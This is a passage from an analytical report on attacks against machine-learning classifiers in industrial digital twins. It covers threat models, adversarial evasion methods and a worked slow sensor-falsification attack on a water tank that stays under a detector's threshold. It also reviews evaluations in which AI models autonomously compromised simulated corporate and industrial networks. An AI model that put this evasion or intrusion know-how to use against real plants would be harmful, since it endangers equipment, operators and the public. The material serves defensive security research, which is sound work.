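Some readings were missed because the researchers preferred missing part of an attack to raising a false alarm, which could waste a print job of several hours if it came near the end. They note that a process in which missed attacks do more harm would need a different balance. They tested faults and attacks only separately, and they describe no attempt to design an attack that would evade the detector. They also did not study the security of the twins themselves, though they acknowledge that twins, as software, may introduce vulnerabilities of their own.

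### Training a classifier on a twin's data

The printer's detector could learn from normal data alone, but a classifier that identifies particular attacks needs examples of each. Few manufacturers would let researchers sabotage a production line to collect them. A simulation can produce such examples cheaply and safely.

In *Digital Twins of Cyber Physical Systems in Smart Manufacturing for Threat Simulation*, Lo, Win and colleagues built a simulated conveyor belt that carries boxes past a sensor, with a pusher that removes the large ones. They used commercial factory-simulation software for the belt and controlled it with a program on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The set-up cost less than £100. They defined ten scenarios, two with normal speeds and eight with the belt too slow, too fast, running backwards or changing speed erratically. Some changed the speed through the belt's ordinary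 control dial, while others overrode the motor directly.

They ran each scenario ten times, for a minute each time, and recorded data every half second. Each of the 100 runs became one window of 119 time points with six variables, including the belt speed and the dial setting. They trained six types of neural network on 70 runs and tested them on the other 30. Each network takes a whole window and returns one of the ten labels, so it computes no explicit residuals.

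The two best networks each classified 28 of the 30 test runs correctly (93%), and the worst classified 26 correctly (87%), a difference of only two runs. Even for the best networks, a standard 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 79% to 98%. Most of the networks misclassified the erratic speed changes, which Lo and colleagues regard as typical of slow, stealthy attacks. Many of the other scenarios differ mainly in the range of the belt's speed. Speed is one of the inputs, so a few simple rules might separate those scenarios about as well as the networks do.

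The test data also came from the same simulation as the training data. No physical conveyor was involved, so under the strict classification the simulation is a digital model, not a twin. The networks in the study could tell the simulated scenarios apart, but a real belt has worn bearings, slipping boxes and noisy sensors that the simulation may not reproduce. Engineers can narrow this gap with transfer learning, which means training a model on one set of data and then adapting it to another. Su and colleagues cite a fault-diagnosis method that uses this approach to move a model from virtual to physical equipment.

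### Language models and other large models

Digital twins have begun to use large language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. Su and colleagues describe them mainly as a link between the operator and the twin's other software. An operator might type "optimize throughput while keeping temperature below 70°C", and the model would turn this into a quantity to maximise and a temperature limit. Planning software would then work out the settings. The model can also summarise the equipment's state and explain a decision.

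Other large models combine several kinds of data, such as camera images, vibration, sound and written logs. Such a model might link a faint noise to an unusual vibration and identify an unbalanced machine earlier than conventional methods would. Su and colleagues also describe agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. An agent could monitor a plant, find a bottleneck, change a setting and learn from the result.

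In their survey, Su and colleagues are enthusiastic about these uses, but they caution that current language models and simulators based on generative models do not guarantee that their outputs obey physical laws or that a control loop will remain stable. The role of these models in twins is still "largely exploratory". Su and colleagues therefore want people to keep some control. In their example, a power grid's twin may adjust the voltage by itself, but human operators decide whether to cut off customers when the consequences are sensitive.

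Research on using language models in digital twins for security is newer still. In their survey *Advancing Security with Digital Twins*, Airehenbuwa, Hasan and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers had yet to explore it. Three of the four researchers then helped write *AgenticTwin*, which describes a weather twin that passes its classifier's results to language models. When the classifier detects an anomaly, the software records the time, measurements, predictions, residuals and label. One agent suggests a cause, another finds similar past events and a third recommends a remedy. A supervising agent combines their answers for the operator.

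Hasan and colleagues report that dividing the work among agents improved both the diagnoses and the recommended remedies. They tested the system on real weather data to which they had added artificial faults. The classifier, not the language models, decides whether an anomaly has occurred, so if it misses one, the agents receive no record to explain.

A wrong label can also affect the explanation. The agents consult a small database of faults, whose entry for drift lists sensor ageing and calibration shift as possible causes and recalibration as the remedy. The entry does not mention tampering. If someone slowly altered a sensor's readings and the classifier labelled the result "drift", the operator might receive a plausible recommendation to recalibrate a sensor that was working correctly.

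## Why a classifier in a twin becomes an attack surface

A classifier can assign a wrong label because of sensor noise, wear or a badly chosen threshold. Such errors become a security problem when someone can cause them deliberately and do harm with them. The argument that this could happen in a digital twin has four premises:

1. Someone other than the owner can influence the classifier's inputs or its training data.
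2. Some change that this person could feasibly make causes a wrong output.
3. The output affects what the physical entity does.
4. No independent check catches the error in time.

All four conditions must hold for the same attacker and the same installation. A laboratory attack on one classifier and a break-in at an unrelated plant do not amount to a working attack on either.

### Evidence for and against each premise

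Past break-ins, security tests, and audits of passwords and network connections are evidence about whether anyone other than the owner, including a resentful employee, can influence the data. If nobody else can, the classifier may still make mistakes, but engineers can estimate how often from past operation. Deliberate errors don't follow that pattern, because an attacker can wait until an error would do the most damage.

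Experiments on the trained model can test whether a change to the data produces a wrong output, but an attacker must also be able to make that change. A researcher with a file of recorded data can alter any number in it, without a time limit. An intruder at the water tank might control only the level sensor and would have three minutes to choose each false reading. If no feasible change produces a wrong output, the intruder can send false data but the classifier's label stays correct. It is difficult to prove that no feasible change works, because the failure of one attack method leaves all the others untested.

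Whether a classifier's output affects the equipment depends on the plant's design. Testing the classifier alone can't establish this; it has to be checked in the control software, the wiring and the operators' written procedures. If a classifier only sorts last year's recordings for an engineer's report, wrong labels could waste the engineer's time but wouldn't directly affect the equipment.

A check is independent only if the attack that misleads the classifier doesn't also mislead the check. A float that mechanically shuts the tank's inlet at 790 millimetres would qualify, because it uses neither the level sensor nor the network. With a working float, a false label could interrupt the water supply but could not make the tank overflow.

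Voas and colleagues suggest a check used for highly critical software, in which engineers write several versions of a program independently, run them in parallel and use a voting program to choose the final output. Applying this method to several independently built twins of the same tank would expose an error in one twin's model. But if all the twins read the same level sensor, a false reading would affect them all.

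People are often the last check, and they need time to respond. If the inlet shuts while the plant keeps drawing water, the tank's level can fall through the whole safe range in 18 minutes, too fast for an operator who needs 20 minutes to get there. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) warn in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* that people may also misread a twin's output or take the wrong action, especially when they have too much to watch or too little training. Relying heavily on automation can make them less aware of what the equipment is doing.

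An attacker may attack the check itself. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* (Zemskov, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites the Triton malware, which used two previously unknown software flaws to run its own code on Triconex controllers. Plants install these controllers to shut equipment down when a process becomes dangerous.

### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. Without one, a claim that an attack succeeds 90% of the time is hard to interpret, because the figure might hold only for an attacker who can do almost anything.

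An attacker's goal determines which classifier errors are useful. Someone who wants the tank to overflow needs the classifier to label a dangerous water level "normal". Someone who wants to stop production may need only a run of false "faulty" labels. A competitor who wants to learn how much water the plant uses would copy the records without changing any labels.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's parameters, to black-box, where they see only its inputs and outputs. Patterson and colleagues' attack on the vehicle twin was white-box. Many realistic cases fall in between, as when an intruder might steal a copy of the historian and train a similar classifier on it. Attackers can also learn about equipment from the physical traces it leaves. Zemskov and colleagues cite research that recovered keystrokes from the sound of a keyboard, and other work in which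 the noise of an automated DNA synthesiser put the sequences it was making at risk.

Access means the ability to read or change particular data at particular times. An attacker who could change the training data last month has different options from one who can change a sensor reading now. Someone could know every parameter of a published model and still have no way to send it a reading, so knowledge doesn't guarantee access. To some extent, each can make up for a lack of the other. An attacker who controls every reading may need to know little about the classifier, but with control of only one sensor, they may need to know exactly how the classifier uses it.

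### Entry points in each part of the twin

| Part | What an attacker could do there | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Replace or miscalibrate a device | False input |
| Sensing link | Alter, replay, delay or block readings | False, late or missing input |
| Historian | Alter past measurements or labels | Faulty training data |
| Model files | Change parameters, thresholds or updates | Wrong output from correct input |
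| Operator display | Show a false state or hide an alarm | None, but nobody sees the correct label |
| Command link | Send or alter commands | None, unless a classifier approves commands |

Attacks on the display and the command link can do serious harm, so they are a reason to protect the twin. But they usually don't require the classifier to make a mistake, so they aren't evidence that the classifier is weak.

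Sensors are often within reach of ordinary employees. According to Zemskov and colleagues, staff with full access to industrial equipment can install, copy or replace devices, and a dishonest manufacturer could compromise a component before the plant buys it. Encryption can stop someone from altering a message in transit, but it gives little protection against this kind of tampering, because a miscalibrated sensor will send a false measurement even over a secure link.

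An intruder on the sensing link can sit between two devices and pass on altered messages, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. Delaying messages can be enough to disrupt a fast process, though a delay of a few seconds would hardly affect the water tank. Zemskov and colleagues describe how researchers exploited mobile networks to significantly delay the remote control of surgery. An intruder could also jam a wireless signal or flood the network with traffic, so that the twin stops receiving data. Lam and colleagues add that a rogue twin could impersonate the real one and supply false data or unauthorised commands to other systems.

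The historian and the model files are potential targets even when the attacker has no access during operation. Engineers who retrain a classifier on altered records may build the attacker's errors into it. Lam and colleagues warn that unexpected changes in a continuously learning model may go unnoticed. They also list malicious updates, mismatched versions and unpatched components as risks to the software.

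For the command link, Zemskov and colleagues cite a case similar to the water tank example. Murillo and colleagues showed that an attacker could keep the pumps in a water system off and leave a tank empty by changing the settings of an industrial controller, with no classifier involved.

### NIST's five features

Most of these threats also exist in plants without twins. In their report for NIST, Voas and colleagues identify five features of digital twins that need special attention: large numbers of sensors, centralised measurements, a visual representation of the object, remote control, and shared standards for describing objects. They say the list is not exhaustive.

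A modern building may have thousands of sensors, and each is another possible source of false data. Many are cheap, network-connected devices with little computing power and few upgrade options, so strong protection may be impractical. As with the tank, an attacker could mislead the operator through the twin's visual representation or use its high-level remote controls.

Shared standards are more of a future concern, since most present systems use proprietary formats. These standards are meant to let any twin software load a description of any object, which could also make an attack easier to repeat elsewhere. Descriptions may also build on one another. For example, a pumping station's description might include a pump's, so tampering with the pump's description could affect every station that uses it.

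A twin changes the attacker's task most by centralising an object's data and control connections. Voas and colleagues point out that the number and distribution of separate sensors and controllers can prevent an attacker from taking complete control of the object or getting a complete view of it. But they write that someone who compromises the twin has "total access to all data about the instrumented object".

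The twin's server receives measurements from the tank's level sensor and two flow meters, and it sends the inflow target. An attacker who breaks into that one server could therefore gain access to the classifier's inputs and a way to affect the equipment. Otherwise, the attacker would have to take over the sensor, both meters and the valve's controller one at a time.

Centralisation can also make a wrong label easier to produce. An attacker who controls only the level sensor can report a falling level, but the flow meters will still show more water entering than leaving, and the residual will grow. An attacker with access to the server could change all three measurements so that they agree.

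A well-designed twin does not allow "total access". Voas and colleagues themselves recommend letting staff see only the data they need, and a server can keep the software that reads measurements separate from the software that sends commands. Many plants also centralised their data in a historian or control room long before they had a twin. Centralisation also helps defenders, because software that receives all the measurements can detect contradictions between them. Voas and colleagues argue from how twins work and do not measure how much easier an attack becomes.

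Lam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of earlier reviews. They regard malware, stolen privileges and intercepted messages as ordinary threats that have greater effects in a twin, because a twin depends on a continuous flow of trustworthy data. Their review is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how often such attacks happen.

### Does an attacker need machine learning?

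An attacker who can write false sensor readings may not need to study a classifier to do harm, and clearly would not if the tank's twin had no classifier. Suppose such a twin controls the inflow, the water is at 700 millimetres and rising, and the attacker makes the sensor report 550 from then on. The twin would never lower the inflow, and the water would reach the safe limit of 800 in half an hour.

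The same attack is obvious with a classifier. The twin expects 710 millimetres and receives 550, so the residual is −160. If the residual's standard deviation is 4 millimetres, as before, the reading is 40 standard deviations below the prediction.

An attacker who repeats an old genuine reading can go undetected a little longer. In the earlier example of a stuck sensor, the first two residuals were −10 and −15 millimetres. A classifier with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, or 12 millimetres, would therefore raise an alarm at the second reading, six minutes after the last genuine one.

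A patient attacker could do better by setting each reading 2 millimetres further below the true level than the last. Because the twin moves its estimate halfway towards every reading, it partly adapts to the false data, and the residual settles at −4 millimetres. That is only one standard deviation, so a classifier that checks each reading separately would probably miss it. After two and a half hours, the reported level would be 100 millimetres too low, and the water would be at about 800 millimetres while the twin estimated 700.

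A classifier that averaged ten readings could catch this. If random errors in the readings were independent, the average would normally vary by only about 1.3 millimetres, and an average of −4 millimetres would be about three times that. The attacker could make the changes even smaller, but the attack would then take longer, giving someone more time to check the tank.

None of these attacks uses machine learning, so the objection is partly right. A calculated attack on the classifier becomes useful when simple falsification would set off an alarm and slow falsification would take too long. This is more likely if the classifier combines many signals and the attacker controls only a few. Researchers test such cases in experiments on evasion and on false data that is consistent with the twin's model.

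An alarm doesn't necessarily prevent harm either. At 12:03 in the earlier example, the tank's twin was about to lower the inflow. A crude false reading at that moment would set off the alarm and make the twin withhold its command, so the water would reach the limit in just under 27 minutes unless the operator acted. If the twin instead lowered the inflow to 1.6 cubic metres an hour after every alarm, the level would fall, and the operator would have just over an hour before it reached 500. The classifier detects the attack in both designs, but the second gives the operator more than twice as long to respond.

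### Twins as a defence

Digital twins can make a plant more secure. A twin predicts what the equipment should be doing, so an intruder has to fool the operator and also make the false data match that prediction. Balta and colleagues' software detected much of the false temperature data on the 3D printer. Zemskov and colleagues report that a twin called DHALSIM was used to identify the attack that kept the water pumps off.

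Software that detects attacks in this way is a classifier, so the four premises apply to it too. Zemskov and colleagues note that attackers with wide access to an industrial network can change settings, generate false data and manipulate traffic, and that these actions can compromise the anomaly detectors in twins.

Deceiving a detector is usually less harmful than deceiving a classifier that controls equipment. A detector that wrongly returns "normal" does not move a valve, so the attacker still has to do something else, such as send a false command. A plant with a deceived detector is in much the same position as a plant without one, unless its staff have come to rely on the detector and let their other checks lapse. The detector also adds software that needs access to the plant's data.

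If the detector can stop the machinery automatically through a command link, an attacker can interrupt production by causing a false alarm. An engineer can reduce this risk by limiting the detector to reading data and raising alarms, but this slows the response to real attacks.

### How hard is it to get access?

An attacker may need to get through several networks to reach a sensor or a twin. Engineers often separate industrial equipment from office computers, and an outsider may know little about either. Insiders avoid much of this difficulty. Voas and colleagues also point out that even the most secure networks have some connection to the outside, if only when someone installs new hardware or brings an update on a USB stick.

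Most intrusions begin in familiar ways. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organisations already had'* summarises the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. The NCSC also found that the energy sector still uses many old systems not designed to connect to the internet.

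AI systems may reduce the skill an intruder needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes two of them. "The Last Ones" involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

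In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. A newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

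Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The models also started with access to the network, so the test did not cover the step this objection is about. In July, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company's office and research network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted way to compromise it. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always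 failed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team, only automated protection on its computers. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

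In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with comparable abilities to become available during 2027.

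These tests make it harder to dismiss attacks on the grounds that only a few experts could get into a network. They provide much less evidence about access to industrial sensors, because Zero Energy contained no industrial plant and Cooling Tower had no defenders. The published results also do not describe an attack on a digital twin's classifier.

The classifier's exposure to attack therefore depends on where the twin runs. If the twin's server is on the office network, an intruder there may be able to change the classifier's inputs without entering the industrial network, even if the connection from the plant is one-way.

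## Small changes to the input that change the output

An intruder who can change a classifier's inputs still has to find a change that produces the wrong label. Finding one for a trained model, without altering its parameters, is called evasion. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meter that tracks the level of sulfuric acid in a tank. An attacker slightly alters the reported flow in or out, the anomaly detector does not flag the change, and the acid overflows.

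A very small change to the input can be enough to change the label. In the earlier water tank example, the level was 3 standard deviations above its prediction and the inflow was 2, which gave a distance of 3.6, above the threshold of 3. If an attacker lowers the level reading by 4 millimetres, its residual falls to 2 standard deviations, the distance falls to 2.8, and the label becomes "normal". Raising the reading by 4 millimetres would increase the distance to 4.5.

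An attacker who knew nothing about this classifier could guess the right direction half the time. With many inputs, guessing almost never works, so calculating the direction helps an attacker a great deal.

### Calculating the change

A neural network usually learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. The fast gradient sign method, which Patterson and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss larger:

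x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of inputs to the classifier and x′ is the altered list. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. The method therefore moves every input by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Engineers usually divide each channel by its standard deviation first, so that the same ε suits both temperatures and pressures.

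A linear classifier shows why small changes to the input can change the output. Suppose it has 100 inputs, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1, and adds the results to get a score. It returns "faulty" if the score is above zero. A faulty machine produces a score of 0.5, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

The score rises with every input, so the attacker lowers all 100 inputs by 0.1 each. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Together they lower it by 1.0 to −0.5, which changes the label to "normal".

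If the attacker instead chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out. The total change is typically √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, a tenth of the directed change. The chance that random signs lower the score by 0.5 or more is about one in 3.5 million.

The advantage of a directed change over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is tenfold for 100 equally weighted inputs and a hundredfold for 10,000. A classifier can therefore be very reliable when its sensors are noisy and still be easy to fool deliberately, so testing it with random noise is a poor guide to how it would respond to a directed change.

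Over a small enough range of inputs, neural networks behave almost linearly, with the gradient taking the place of the weights. The gradient changes as the input changes, so a stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient at each step and moves the input back whenever it goes outside the permitted limits.

Both methods need the model's parameters, so they are white-box attacks. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because they consider them less realistic against working cyber-physical systems. That seems right for an outsider, but an intruder who has copied the twin's model files has everything a white-box attack requires. Without the files, an attacker can train a similar model on stolen data and hope that an input that fools it also fools the original. A black-box attacker who can query the model repeatedly can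 also try many altered inputs and keep the ones that work best.

### How physical limits restrict the attacker

Researchers developed many of these methods on photographs, where an attacker can usually change every pixel. In a plant, the attacker may control only a few channels. In the linear example, an attacker who controls all 100 inputs can lower the score by 0.5 by moving each one 0.05 standard deviations. An attacker who controls only 3 has to move each one about 1.7 standard deviations, which is much easier to notice.

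The false values must also be ones that the sensor could report. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker on the acid tank has to know the sensor's highest possible reading, since anything above it would be obviously fake. If a sensor reports only whole millimetres, a calculated change of 0.3 millimetres may disappear in rounding. Similarly, an intruder trying to hide an attack from a network traffic classifier can often change the message rate but not the protocol, because changing the protocol would stop the attack from working.

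Timing further restricts which false values an attacker can use. If a classifier processes ten readings at once and moves its window forward one reading at a time, each reading appears in ten windows. A false value chosen to fool the current window must also work in the next nine, which will include genuine readings the attacker doesn't yet know.

Readings are also related to one another. Fuel use rises when a driver presses the accelerator, so a false fuel reading that doesn't match the pedal's position may trigger an alarm even if the value is ordinary. An attacker can look for changes that fit the twin's physical model, but there are fewer of them.

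These restrictions don't guarantee safety, because a harmful change may still satisfy all of them. But an attack on data without these restrictions can do more than an intruder could.

### The attack on the vehicle twin

In their experiment, Patterson and colleagues added random noise to the data. Their title describes a white-box attack on a digital twin, and their introduction describes the fast gradient sign method, but the experiment did not use that method or any knowledge of the network's parameters. They left gradient attacks to future work.

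The twin was a neural network that modelled a vehicle's engine, transmission, fuel system and brakes. An anomaly detector from the team's earlier research used the twin to label sequences of readings. For each channel in a sequence, the researchers drew random noise from a bell-shaped distribution with the same standard deviation as the channel's readings. They added noise to 3 of the 15 channels: the rate of fuel use, the position of the accelerator pedal and the selected gear.

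In one example, the original sequence had a Mahalanobis distance of 5.79 and the label "normal". Adding the noise raised the distance to 9.72 and changed the label to "anomaly". The paper doesn't state the threshold, which must lie between these two distances.

Patterson and colleagues write on their conference poster that the attack makes the classifier label a normal observation as an anomaly, which matches the example. In the paper, they claim the opposite, that an adversary can make the classifier label a true anomaly as normal. The difference matters for safety because a false alarm might send a healthy truck to the workshop, while a missed anomaly could leave a truck with failing brakes on the road.

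Random noise is a poor way to hide a fault because, if it passes straight into the residuals, it tends to increase the distance. In the tank example, the squared distance was 9 + 4 = 13. Noise as large as the normal variation in each residual would add an average of 1 per residual, raising the squared distance to 15. The typical distance would rise from 3.6 to about 3.9, further above the threshold, although an unusual draw of noise could still lower it.

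The noise in the vehicle experiment was also large. Noise that varies as much as the signal raises the channel's standard deviation by about 41%. Because gears are whole numbers, such noise would also produce values between gears, which no working sensor would report. According to the poster, the researchers chose the three channels because they are related, and independent noise disrupts that relationship. The detector's alarm was arguably correct, since the altered data no longer described a normal vehicle.

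The experiment shows that someone who can write false data to three channels can set off this detector. Such a person could waste a fleet's maintenance budget, or stop the equipment if the twin shuts it down automatically after an alarm. But the paper gives no success rate over many sequences, and a loose connection might produce similar noise without any attacker. An experiment to support the claim about missed faults would have to start with a real fault, change the data only to values a vehicle's sensors could produce, and bring the distance below the threshold.

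### Four surrogate models of a heat exchanger

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, ran a much larger experiment that actually searched for harmful inputs. They trained four surrogate models of a type of heat exchanger that engineers have studied for advanced nuclear reactors. The models are neural operators, networks that learn to turn the conditions around a piece of equipment into a map of what happens inside it.

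Each model had 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. It returned the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in all. The researchers ran 1,546 simulations, each taking 45 to 90 minutes. They trained the models on 1,236 of them and kept 310 for testing. The trained models took about 2 milliseconds per prediction, and their average error on the test cases was between 1.3% and 1.5%.

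Roy and colleagues built the attack with differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. It starts with a set of candidate attacks, each of which lists a few inputs and a false value for each. It tries them on the model, combines them to make new candidates, and keeps those that do more damage. Each false value had to be within one standard deviation of the average for that type of input. An attack took about two minutes.

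The error measures an attack's damage by comparing the model's prediction before and after the change. It is the size of the difference across all the outputs, divided by the size of the original prediction. This table gives the percentage of attacks that produced an error above 30%.

| Model | 1 input altered | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
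| NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Random changes, all four models | 0–0.6 | 0–1.9 | 0.3–3.9 | 0.6–8.7 |

The models had almost the same accuracy on clean data but very different success rates under attack, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown which was most vulnerable. Random changes within the same limits rarely worked. Comparing them with the search is somewhat uneven, because Roy and colleagues made 50 random attempts per case, while the search could try about 6,000 candidates even when it altered only one input. But with three altered inputs, the search succeeded against S-DeepONet 94.5% of the time and random changes 1.0%, a gap that is probably too large to be explained by the number of attempts.

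Roy and colleagues write in their abstract that altering "fewer than 1%" of the inputs raises the error to between 37% and 63%. In their results, however, altering one of the 102 inputs, just under 1%, never produced an error above 40% in any model. The 63% error is the worst case for S-DeepONet and required altering at least three inputs, or almost 3%. NOMAD's worst case, 48%, required altering at least five.

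The abstract also describes the failures as "completely undetectable" by standard checks. The check used raises an alarm if the model's output is more than three standard deviations from its usual range. All the successful attacks on one input passed this check. Those on three or more inputs did the most damage, but only 0% to 28% of them passed, depending on the model.

#### How much of the error comes from the model

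The changes in this experiment were few but not necessarily small. Suppose the fluid enters at 4.0 metres a second and the false reading is 4.77, which the rules allowed. Given that reading, even a perfect simulation would predict a flow about 19% faster than the real one, with larger pressure differences. Roy and colleagues would count this as error because they compare each prediction with the model's earlier prediction, not with the correct flow for the altered input. Some of the error in their table would therefore occur even with a flawless model.

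The result still matters to an operator, who would see the wrong flow in either case. But a better model would help only with the errors that the model adds, and the rest would require trustworthy measurements.

The false values may also be easier to detect than Roy and colleagues suggest. In all their simulations, the heat along the wall followed the same smooth curve, scaled up or down, so a false value at one point could be within its usual range and still stand out from its neighbours. They argue that the altered inputs would pass a check based on the Mahalanobis distance, but their calculation treats the inputs as independent. Values along a smooth curve are strongly correlated, and a proper check would account for this correlation.

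#### Why some models were easier to attack

To explain the differences, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly each input affects the whole output. If s is that sensitivity for one input, the effective number of sensitive inputs is:

d = (sum of all s)² ÷ (sum of all s²)

If one input has all the influence, d is 1. If 100 inputs have equal influence, as in the linear example, d is 100, and an attacker who alters three of them can produce only 3% of the possible effect. The measured values of d were 1.0 for POD-DeepONet, 4.4 for S-DeepONet, and about 32 for both MIMONet and NOMAD.

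This explains much of the table. MIMONet and NOMAD became steadily easier to attack as the search altered more inputs. POD-DeepONet's vulnerability hardly changed, because there was almost nothing left to exploit after the first input. It also builds every prediction from a small set of fixed patterns, which kept its worst error to 37%. S-DeepONet has a few influential inputs, but its design doesn't limit the error in this way.

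Roy and colleagues describe POD-DeepONet's sensitivity as low, but they average it over all 102 inputs, nearly all of which have no effect. Their figures imply that its one important input is more influential than a typical sensitive input in any of the other models. That would explain why it was the easiest of the four to push past 30% by changing a single input. Four models are too few to test this explanation properly, but engineers could measure each input's influence before they install a surrogate.

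The researchers also compared their search with projected gradient descent. On NOMAD with ten altered inputs, the gradient attack succeeded in 82% of cases and the search in 66%. On POD-DeepONet, the gradient attack succeeded in at most 6% of cases and the search in 34%. An engineer who had tried only the gradient attack might have concluded that POD-DeepONet was safe.

#### From the experiment to a plant

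None of the four models is a classifier, although other software could apply a threshold to their outputs. The models do not predict temperature, although Roy and colleagues discuss hotspots and thermal safety margins. They did not attack an operating twin or plant, and they state that their work assumes an intruder who can already alter the readings.

The search would be difficult to run against a live system. If the model accepted one set of readings every three minutes, as the water tank's twin does, testing 6,000 candidates would take more than 12 days, and someone might notice the false readings. An attacker would realistically need a copy of the model, or a separate way to query it without affecting the plant. Anyone with a copy can also use gradients, so calling the attack black-box makes it sound easier than it would be.

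### A twin's classifier in a nuclear testbed

The experimental control system that Spirito and Lamb describe contains a classifier. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology connected a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor to a real programmable logic controller, the kind of small industrial computer that operates valves and pumps. The digital twins read data from the controller every 50 milliseconds and evaluated it in 100-second windows.

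The classifier used seven variables from one steam generator to classify the plant as running steadily or changing power. The researchers built two versions. The first was a linear support vector classifier, which they tuned by hand. They used automated software to choose the second, which labels new data by finding the most similar stored examples. On live data from the simulator, both versions were right more than 98% of the time.

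The linear version has the same form as the earlier example with 100 weights, so anyone who obtained its seven weights could calculate the smallest input change that reverses a label. The other version has no useful gradient, but an attacker with the stored examples could move the input towards the nearest ones with the opposite label. The researchers tested neither attack, so the accuracy figures apply only when nobody interferes with the classifier.

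Spirito and Lamb did send false live data. They imagined an insider who had access to the control system's network during a shutdown and placed a computer between the controller and the twins. By falsifying the reported position of a valve, this attacker could make the control system shut down the simulated reactor. This was a false alarm, like the one in the vehicle experiment. The researchers had simulated a malfunction of the same valve when they set up the fault detector, so the false data imitated a known fault, which the detector is supposed to respond to. They do not report how often the steady-or-changing classifier was wrong during the attack.

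In a separate test, altering the training data had a "minimal" effect on the classifier but badly damaged a model that forecasts water flow.

Spirito and Lamb also discuss adversarial reprogramming, which means choosing inputs that make a model perform a task its owner never intended. Their example, a short script they call notional, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input and runs the model on the result. Because the script does not use the model to choose the noise, it would not direct the model towards a new task, or even towards a particular wrong answer. Patterson and colleagues likewise describe a calculated attack but use random numbers in their demonstration.

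The journal article on the same project, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, compares the hand-tuned and automated designs. Its abstract concludes that both resisted the attacks about equally well, "proving that neither is inherently more secure". A few attacks on one testbed can't prove that, and none of the attacks described in the report searched for the inputs most harmful to each design. Yockey (2023), in *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems*, describes similar tests on a second reactor simulator. Neither testbed included a real reactor.

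### Making a classifier harder to fool

Three methods from research on image classifiers could in principle protect a digital twin by making the output respond less to small changes in the input. This is easier to justify for photographs, where changing each pixel slightly never changes what the picture shows, than for sensor data, where a small change may be the first sign of a fault.

**Adversarial training** adds attacked examples to the training data. For each example, the software looks for the change within a limit ε that causes the greatest loss, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version. For a linear classifier, the worst change moves the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which was 1.0 in the earlier example. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a smaller total size.

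The main drawback of adversarial training is the computing time it needs. If the software takes ten gradient steps to find each attack, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training. Each of Roy and colleagues' models took roughly seven or eight hours to train, so adversarial training would take three or four days. It also often reduces accuracy on clean data, and it may give little protection against larger changes or kinds of attack that the training did not include.

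Choosing ε for a twin is a difficult compromise. In the slow attack on the water tank, the false readings kept the residual at −4 millimetres. A detector trained to ignore any change of up to 4 millimetres in every reading would miss that attack, along with any real leak that produced the same pattern.

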